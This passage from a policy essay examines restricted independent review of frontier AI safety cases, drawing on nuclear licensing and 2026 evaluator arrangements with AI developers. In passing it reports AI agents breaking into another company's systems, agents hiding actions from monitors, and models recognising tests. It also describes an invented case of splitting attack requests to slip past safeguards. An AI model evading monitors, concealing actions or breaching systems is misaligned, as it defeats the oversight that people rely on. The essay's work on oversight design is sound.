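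The reviewers also found problems in the reasoning that access would not have fixed. DeepMind claimed that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm and labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short argument by analogy. They also pointed out that the case depended on the model lacking certain abilities that developers are trying to improve, because some of them make a model more useful. They wanted DeepMind to say what observations would make it stop relying on the case.

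The paper advises reviewers to obtain at least the following from a developer:

- the purpose of the safety case and the decisions it supports;
- a precise definition of the safety claim;
- a description of the system, who will use it and under what oversight;
- how long the case remains valid, and why;
- the hazard analyses and other engineering documents behind it.

This list suggests which parts of a safety case to publish and which to restrict. A developer could probably publish the first two items in full, and outline the third and fourth, without helping an attacker or a competitor much. The hazard analyses are more likely to need restricted access, because they may describe how safeguards could fail. The paper also recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and compare their answer with the developer's. They can begin this work from public material.

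### Examining a whole company

A risk report covers what the company decides to write about. Frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, is broader. It uses deep access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. No one seems to have fully audited a frontier developer in this way, but two projects in 2026 came closer than a model test does.

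In the first, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and look at unpublished evidence about how the companies control AI agents. METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) opens with an assurance that, except where it says otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

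The second project followed an incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes narrow terms. Three researchers spent six days on seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

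They had planned to spend two days there. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had kept to that plan, they might have reported on an incomplete record. An NRC intervenor in that position could at least have asked the board to order disclosure.

The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI's redactions had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they chose to write and redact. An intervenor in a licensing case does not have this worry, because the applicant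 cannot stop later critics from requesting a hearing.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on embedded evaluators, and his company said assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing began, and that developers should still be able to protect sensitive information.

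Negotiations over the details were difficult. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors, and the two sides discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person with experience of such dealings said that redactions lead to arguments because information a company regards as a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

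Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by firms that were new to this work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

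OpenAI's reply is broadly consistent with what it said in September, since it had always reserved the right to protect sensitive information. Anthropic's reply is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a company that can refuse to approve a report has editorial control over it, even if it intends to give up that power once it knows the evaluator better. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the talks, but Anthropic confirmed its right to approve reports by new evaluators.

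Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings, though it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covered. For METR, this was a substantial improvement on the reviews earlier in the year, when Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether.

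Other evaluators had weaker terms. Anthropic was developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- The third offers employee-like access with similar publication rights to the second.

METR was in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in the first, and reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. That prospect gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company while it still needs the company's approval to publish. It is reasonable for a developer to start with limited access if it doesn't yet know how well an evaluator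 protects secrets, but this only justifies letting the developer control redactions, not the evaluator's conclusions.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and what readers can no longer check.

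A more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and rumours, since an employee may be mistaken about a project. But some safety problems, such as pressure to finish a test early, may leave no written record, and OpenAI could block publication of their details by declining to confirm them.

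Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, staff who believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired will say less in interviews. In mid-October METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews would stay private.

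The blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, so a company can satisfy it while giving evaluators far less access than Altman promised.

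Under the terms Anthropic and Apollo have described, an evaluator who thinks a redaction is unjustified can complain publicly but cannot ask a neutral person for a ruling. A public complaint may work well for METR, whose opinion journalists and other researchers take seriously. It would probably do less for a small, little-known evaluator, particularly one that still needs approval to publish.

### What the law requires

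California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish certain safety documents. They may redact information only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

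These duties resemble the first steps at the NRC, but SB 53 requires no sworn affidavit, and developers can publish a redacted document without an official approving the redactions. The law gives outside evaluators no right to read the unredacted version. Large developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but SB 53 does not require an independent audit. The law also exempts the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the state from California's public records law.

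Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require frontier developers to undergo audits. In Europe, companies that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not specifying what this means in practice. A company that offers a week of black-box testing and an evaluator that wants a month with the model's internal data could both claim that the Code supports them.

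### Proposed levels of access

Researchers have tried to make such terms more precise by defining levels of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (AL) for tests of dangerous capabilities and link them to the Code's different standards for what is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

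| Level | What the outsider gets or can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can query the model; receives minimal information | Common practice |
| AL2 | Can see some of the model's internal data; receives substantial information | The state of the art, according to its proposers |
| AL3 | Can examine and modify the whole model; receives comprehensive information | Mostly a proposal |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information; mainly assesses a particular system | The most thorough practice as of January 2026 |
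| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Takes progressively less on trust; at AAL-4, can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic does not fit neatly into either scale. METR's employees see far more than a typical tester, but they have no access to the models' design, which AL3 would presumably include. The arrangement also has some features of AAL-2, such as greater access to unpublished information and attention to the company's practices. Brundage and colleagues' description of current practice may therefore already be out of date for METR's work with Anthropic, though probably not for most other evaluators and companies.

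The higher levels would be riskier for developers. AL3, for example, would let an evaluator retrain a model to remove its safeguards. This could help the evaluator find hidden abilities, but the modified model would be dangerous if it leaked. Even AL2 carries some risk, because an outsider can sometimes work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to different words. Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL3 for cases such as a very large increase in a model's abilities, and think AL1 may be enough for a minor update.

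Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Only part of an audit team would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would read the full version. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from wider access, so the paper's estimates of the benefits should be examined carefully. These contributors' experience also makes them well placed to know what evaluators lack.

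The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a report by Hurel and colleagues on the security risks of giving evaluators access to AI systems. The report draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI developers, and received funding from Google. It identifies six types of access, ranging from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and rates each against seven kinds of risk. These include theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that continues after the evaluator's work has ended.

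The report then matches the risks with safeguards and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Several of the principles would be familiar to a nuclear licensing board: limiting access to what people need to know, sharing as little data as the task requires, and ending access on a fixed date. The framework as a whole is still a proposal, but developers and evaluators already use some of its safeguards, such as non-disclosure agreements.

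The AI evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key giving access to public AI models, and that attackers had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed that neither incident had exposed sensitive information. An evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them, so a successful attack could do more damage than a leak from a single company's reviewer.

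More access to a model's internals does not always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it could use. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model when the auditor was measuring whether the model treated two groups differently. Seeing the internals was decisive, however, for detecting a developer who passed off the response to one question as the response to another. The first two audits used small models that the researchers had built, so the results may not apply to frontier systems. But they suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal a model's design could sometimes offer an evaluator more queries instead, unless the evaluator needs to check the developer's honesty.

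## Designing restricted review of a frontier AI safety case

A nuclear licensing board can make a company show its evidence to a critic because Congress created the hearing and the company needs the licence. Anyone who wants similar review of a frontier AI safety case has to establish that authority first. They can then decide who the reviewers will be, what they may read, where and for how long they will work, what the company must answer, and what everyone else will be told.

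Larkfield, a fictional developer, wants to release a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write programs to exploit them. This example assumes a law, which does not exist today, requiring developers to file a safety case with an agency before releasing a model this capable. In its safety case, Larkfield claims that the public version would give ordinary users little help with a serious cyberattack, because safeguards block most such requests and a monitoring system catches people who get past them. A hospital association, whose members have suffered ransomware attacks, doubts this.

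### Legal basis and a neutral decision-maker

A contract is the quickest basis for review, since it needs only a willing developer, but the developer can refuse, or agree only to terms it likes. Governments could make review a condition of buying AI, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. That would bind only the companies that want to sell to governments. A statute could bind every developer and punish readers who leak, but it might take years to pass, and its details could soon be out of date.

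Such an AI law could follow Section 181 of the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress set the aim of protecting secrets with "minimum impairment" of a party's rights and left the procedures to the agency. The agency's rules should also explain why outsiders need to see the evidence, because the FCC lost *CBS v. FCC* after failing to explain why they needed to see the contracts it wanted to disclose.

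Someone must also settle disputes between the developer and outside evaluators. At present they mostly bargain. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher and one of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during the week he left, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. According to thezvi, Balesni says nobody could tell him why these talks were necessary. He is not a neutral witness, but the published terms do fall short of the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for resolving disputes. A private protocol may settle many disagreements, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press a dispute.

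Agency staff could decide instead, as they do initially at the NRC, but they may then have to defend their own review against the critic. The Catawba board, which was separate from the staff, accepted an expert whom the staff had rejected. This supports using a neutral decision-maker with technical knowledge. Three judges might be too slow for an AI case, so the Larkfield review has one neutral officer and two technical advisers. The officer decides who gets access, what the company must produce and what it may redact.

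How reviewers are paid also affects their independence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports an exchange in which Miles Brundage raised the idea of pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". His institute, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models. Larkfield therefore pays a fee into a common fund, from which the officer pays the reviewers, including those the hospitals nominate. This would spare critics the costs that intervenors bear at the NRC and FERC.

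### Tiers of material

The closest published proposal for AI is *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Oxford. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, sort the evidence behind safety claims into three tiers. Authors would publish evidence when they safely could and show it to a confidential panel when they could not. If even the panel could not see the evidence, authors could still mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or safe to release.

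This last rule is the proposal's most useful idea for anyone designing a restricted review. A company that marks too much information as confidential loses little at the NRC or FERC, but under this rule, withholding information would weaken the company's own argument.

A document's type is a reasonable first guide to its tier. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) ranks information by the risk of sharing it. Organisation charts and policies carry little risk. Procedures carry more, because they show how controls work. Interviews and incident records can reveal where controls fail, and technical material such as model weights is the riskiest to share. A designer still has to check each document's contents, because a technical test score may be harmless and an incident record may contain a working attack.

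| Tier | What Larkfield puts in it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The safety claim, the definition of a serious attack, the intended users, the pass mark for each test, results in broad ranges, and the changes that would make the case out of date | Anyone |
| Protected | The hazard analysis, full test reports, records of past misuse, and the design of the monitoring system | Five reviewers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement |
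| On-site only | Prompts that defeated the safeguards, software flaws that nobody has fixed, the exact triggers for monitoring, and a version of the model without safeguards | Three of the five, after a background check |

Nobody outside Larkfield gets a copy of the weights. Reviewers can test the model without possessing it.

Two NRC practices would help ensure that documents are placed in the right tiers. A named officer of the company would swear to the reason for each marking, as applicants do for trade secrets. Larkfield would also list the title, date and subject of every document it withholds, as parties to an NRC hearing have had to do. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no such list.

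For commercial secrets, the officer could adopt the five-day default in FERC's model order, which favours the challenger. The on-site tier needs an exception, as CEII has under that order, because a missed deadline should not make a working attack public. Some on-site material also loses its sensitivity quickly. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, the flaw no longer needs much protection, so on-site markings should expire on a stated date or event.

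### Eligibility and vetting

The NRC's standing test would exclude few people here, since a publicly available model could affect almost anyone. Its requirement for a specific objection is more useful, because the objection shows which documents a party needs and what expertise its reviewers should have. For example, the hospital association might point out that Larkfield's published tests seem to count only single requests, and ask for any evidence about attackers who split a job into small, harmless-looking steps.

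Developers currently have a large say in who reviews them. OpenAI can approve each member of the research team in many of its November pilots, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. A developer does need some protection against a reviewer who may soon work for a rival. FERC's model order offers a better balance because the company can object to a named reader, but a judge decides whether to exclude them. The officer should be able to dismiss identical objections together, so that a company cannot stall a review by objecting to everyone, as the programmers did in the *CBS* case.

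Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to write for AI than for most fields. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar academics who had received money from a frontier developer in the past 24 months, and make panel members step aside if they had written a paper with the authors under review in the past five years. The main text of their proposal limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes. An appendix also admits evaluators such as METR, if no single developer supplies most of their funding. The appendix's looser rule is more realistic, because a strict rule would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work.

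FERC's check of identity and purpose should be enough for the protected tier. The on-site tier justifies a check closer to the NRC's review of criminal history and employment for SGI. Because that review can take months, the agency would clear people in advance and keep a list.

The officer picks four reviewers from that list: two specialists in attacking and defending computer networks, a researcher who evaluates models, and an engineer who has reviewed safety cases in another industry. The hospital association nominates its lawyer as the fifth reviewer. The two network specialists and the model researcher also work on site.

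### Where reviewers read and test

Sending copies to reviewers is convenient for them but puts others at risk. A secure online reading room that allows notes but not downloads is a reasonable compromise for the protected tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also prohibit local copies and log each reader's access. The agency should run the room so that Larkfield can't monitor its critics.

Reviewers in the on-site tier could work at Larkfield's offices or in a neutral building. A neutral building would give them more privacy, but Larkfield would have to move a dangerous model there, which would create a new opportunity for theft. The reviewers therefore work at Larkfield's offices, on computers whose logs only the officer can read.

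Outside reviewers can do useful work under tight physical controls. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, whose company-issued devices "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers still found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

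Reviewers need access to staff as much as to machines. Under Apollo's terms, evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of review. The Larkfield reviewers can name the employees they want to interview, and the officer arranges private meetings.

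Reviewers also need enough computing power and queries. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing one layer of a language model's internal calculations greatly helped auditors detect its lies, while more queries and computing power helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help them detect kinds of lies they had not trained for. Larkfield could therefore reasonably refuse to reveal its model's whole design, provided the officer could order more access for a specific test.

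### Time allowed

Recent reviews have lasted from six days, for the Hugging Face inquiry, to four months, for Apollo's pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices. Gomez and colleagues cite rapid reviews in other fields that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance.

The invented Larkfield review takes 30 working days:

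| Working days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The agency publishes the public part; critics apply and state their questions; Larkfield objects to any reviewer it distrusts |
| 4–5 | The officer rules on the objections, and the reviewers sign |
| 6–12 | All five reviewers read the protected part and send written questions |
| 13–20 | Three reviewers test the model on site |
| 21–23 | The reviewers draft their findings |
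| 24–26 | Larkfield answers in writing |
| 27–28 | The reviewers retest anything Larkfield has fixed, then both sides meet the officer in a closed session |
| 29–30 | The officer rules on redactions and publishes the summary |

Disputes over markings can proceed at the same time as these steps, because the reviewers can read a disputed passage while the officer considers whether to publish it. The reviewers work 84 person-days, close to the four person-months that six people spent on DeepMind's published safety case. At $250 an hour and eight hours a day, their work would cost $168,000. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow only 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each paper. That may be enough to check whether a paper's evidence matches its claims, but not to test a model thoroughly.

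Thirty working days is six weeks. According to a 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median leading model stays in front for about seven weeks. If Larkfield released its model on the day it filed the safety case, the review would typically end about a week before another model took the lead. Larkfield might lose most of its time in front if it had to wait for the review to end before releasing the model. The NRC's own calendar would be far too slow, because contentions based on SUNSI in the Urenco case were due on day 68 at the earliest, after a typical leading model would have been overtaken.

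The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. A model that loses the lead usually stays in use, so a late review can still protect people. The figure also covers the whole industry, and each developer leads only some of the time. Still, the timetable leaves no time for litigation. In the *CBS* case, the court suspended access for more than five months.

Reviewers would save the most time by not repeating the whole review for each release. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, and findings about a company's governance slowest. Larkfield's chain of command and weight security might need a full review only once a year. Each new model would then need only fresh tests and a check of what had changed.

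### The company's duty to answer

An evaluator under contract can usually ask the developer questions, but the developer can decide how fully to answer. At the NRC, an intervenor with an admitted contention eventually gets a decision with reasons. A designer could copy the NRC's full hearing, with written testimony and questions from judges, but it would take longer than six weeks.

A shorter procedure would require Larkfield to answer each numbered question in writing and identify the evidence for its answer. If it refused, the officer could either order it to answer or record that the claim lacked support. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Larkfield's three days to respond to the draft serve that purpose.

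The right to an answer should include a retest of any fix the developer reports. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Reviewers who find an urgent danger should also be able to tell the agency immediately, without waiting for the closed session.

The officer would decide only whether Larkfield had answered and whether its evidence supported its claims. Whether Larkfield may release the model depends on how much risk society should accept, which is for the agency or lawmakers to decide.

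### The public record

A public record could be a redacted version of the full report, a summary, or only a statement that a review took place. A redacted report gives readers the most information but takes the longest to prepare. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain such limits publicly, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

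Some developer control over secrets is compatible with independent conclusions. In its June review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, METR (2026) called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. The Larkfield reviewers write their own summary, the company proposes redactions, and the officer decides. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a public statement of 200 to 500 words, which would be long enough for the following invented summary:

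> Five reviewers examined Larkfield's safety case over 30 working days. Three of them tested the model at Larkfield's offices for eight days, with and without its safeguards. Larkfield claims that the public version gives ordinary users little help with a serious cyberattack. Its evidence supports this for people who ask for an attack in a single request, but Larkfield had not tested splitting an attack into small, harmless-looking requests. The reviewers tried this and got substantial help in 7 of 40 attempts. Larkfield then changed its monitoring system, and the reviewers got help in 1 of 20 further attempts. These attempts are too few to establish how much the change helped. Four reviewers think the evidence does not support the claim for organised groups with many accounts, and the fifth disagrees. Larkfield supplied all but two of the documents the reviewers requested, and neither missing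 document concerned the tests above. The officer removed a description of the successful method from this summary, which does not affect the conclusions. These findings expire after six months, or earlier if Larkfield changes the safeguards or gives the model new tools.

The measured success rate fell from 17.5% to 5%, but the 5% comes from one success in 20 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. By a standard statistical calculation, the reviewers would need roughly 100 attempts before the change and 100 after it to have a good chance of confirming an improvement of that size, and the single day for retesting did not allow that many. The warning about the 20 attempts lets the public see this weakness without learning how to carry out the attack.

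The expiry date follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Where the comparison with licensing holds and fails

Licence applications and frontier AI safety cases share a basic problem. Their safety claims rest on evidence that is risky to publish, and the company chooses most of it. Both also set out a chain of claims, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

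But an AI system may change more than a reactor does while a board considers it. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the summer exercise, so METR and Redwood assessed the version that existed on and before the day they arrived. An agency could require Larkfield to freeze one version for the review so that the reviewers would know what they had tested, but users might soon have a different version.

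An expert can often check a nuclear calculation from documents, even if the software is hard to obtain. But many claims about an AI model can be checked only by running it, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR noticed considerable awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol. It argued that ordinary testing before release could not establish whether later models were merely getting better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A reading room alone would therefore leave some of the most important claims untested.

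The shortage of independent experts is also worse in AI. Blue Ridge could turn to a physicist at another non-profit, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, depend on one for access or may join one soon. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that a developer might buy has a conflict of interest, even if it behaves well.

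Licensing boards also have standards to apply, such as the NRC's limit on fuel temperature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI safety and lists how much risk to accept among the unsolved problems. Larkfield's reviewers can report that a method worked 7 times in 40, but they have no law or accepted standard for judging whether that is too often. Until one exists, restricted review will be better at testing whether evidence supports a company's claim than at establishing whether the model is safe enough.

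Finally, a critic of an AI developer has no hearing to join. Litigation is a partial alternative. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court in such a case can require a company to disclose internal records under a protective order. But the records would go mainly to the state's lawyers and experts, and only after the incidents had happened.

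### Objections and replies

Leaks could do irreversible harm. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and someone published the full model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute this to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. The leak is good evidence against giving reviewers copies, but weaker evidence about the risk from reviewers who work on a company's premises and leave with only their memories. The US trade commission's breach record suggests that vetted readers leak mostly through carelessness. However, that record concerns commercial secrets, and it is conjecture that readers would protect secrets equally well if a foreign intelligence service might pay for or steal them.

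Critics who sign a confidentiality agreement may lose the freedom to explain their views, as happened at Catawba. thezvi reports that Transluce cannot make public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. A narrow agreement can limit this loss by protecting specified facts while leaving reviewers free to state their conclusions, disagree with a redaction and use the same information if they find it elsewhere. Apollo's terms show that a developer will accept some of these rights. Reviewers might plausibly speak more freely if a neutral officer chose them, but this is untested.

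A closed review may also create false confidence. Anthropic compared METR's six embedded employees to the inspectors regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Deep access can also produce more material than people can read. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse their material, and acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

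One objection to restricted review is that people may mistake it for an approval. The usual reply is that a report can state what its reviewers did not examine. There is good evidence that small teams find real flaws, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less that the public or politicians read the caveats. A company could quote the favourable sentence from the Larkfield summary and ignore the rest. The agency could forbid the company to advertise the review as an approval, but the objection would still be serious.

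Companies would probably mark too much as secret. FERC's experience justifies this worry, since the agency seems to check few of companies' markings. METR, by contrast, found little to object to in Anthropic's redactions to its report on Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had volunteered for that review and knew that METR would comment on its redactions, so a reluctant company might behave differently. Sworn markings and a neutral judge are possible checks on overmarking, and both have precedents in licensing. Companies would plausibly also mark less if secrecy weakened their claims, but nobody seems to have tested this on frontier developers.

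The remaining concern is that restricted review could delay a model's release. The access disputes at Catawba caused little delay, but only because the NRC staff did not wait for the board. This offers little reassurance for frontier AI, since a review that cannot delay a release may also be unable to prevent a harmful one. Larkfield could lose less time if the review overlapped with its own final tests, though it is only a guess that the two would fit together smoothly. A fair rule would apply to all developers of similarly capable models, so that the most careful company did not lose its lead by cooperating.

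### Three substitutes

A full licensing procedure for AI would need new law. Three simpler arrangements could provide some of its benefits sooner.

| | Contract with the developer | Government institute | Standing panel of cleared critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | Usually the developer | The government | A neutral officer or host institution |
| How soon it could start | Immediately | Soon, where an institute exists | After recruitment and vetting |
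| Main advantage | Deep access to staff and systems | Secure premises and knowledge of secret threats | Independence, and speed once members are cleared |
| Main weakness | The developer can narrow or end it | Outside critics still cannot see the evidence | Few qualified members, who may grow close to the companies |

Reviews under contract have already produced useful findings, and a developer can improve its contracts without waiting for a law. It could agree in advance to an arbitrator, publish the access terms and let someone else choose the evaluators. But a contract covers only what the developer agrees to open to review. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's November pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

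A government institute is the best place to review evidence that could help an attacker immediately. The UK institute has experience with many models, and its staff can handle classified information. However, its position resembles that of the NRC's staff, who can read everything but may share the applicant's assumptions. An institute's priorities can also change with the government. In 2025 the US government refocused its own institute on national security, including possible foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. That institute might not prioritize a hospital association's concerns about a US developer's safeguards.

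The standing panel comes closest to what a protective order achieves. Vishwarupe and colleagues would appoint members for three years and have several institutions host the reviews, so that one funding cut or political change could not stop them. The conference organisers would assign each review, which would prevent authors from choosing the most lenient host. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that accredits auditors and can withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. Both proposals depend on a small group of experts staying independent of companies that can offer them jobs, access and money, and neither has been tested on this in practice.

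If restricted review must begin before legislators act, a panel working under contracts is probably the best choice. Developers would agree to admit any cleared member whom a neutral officer selected, and a government institute would keep the most dangerous material. A developer could still withdraw, but only publicly. The panel would also build the list of vetted reviewers that a later law would need.
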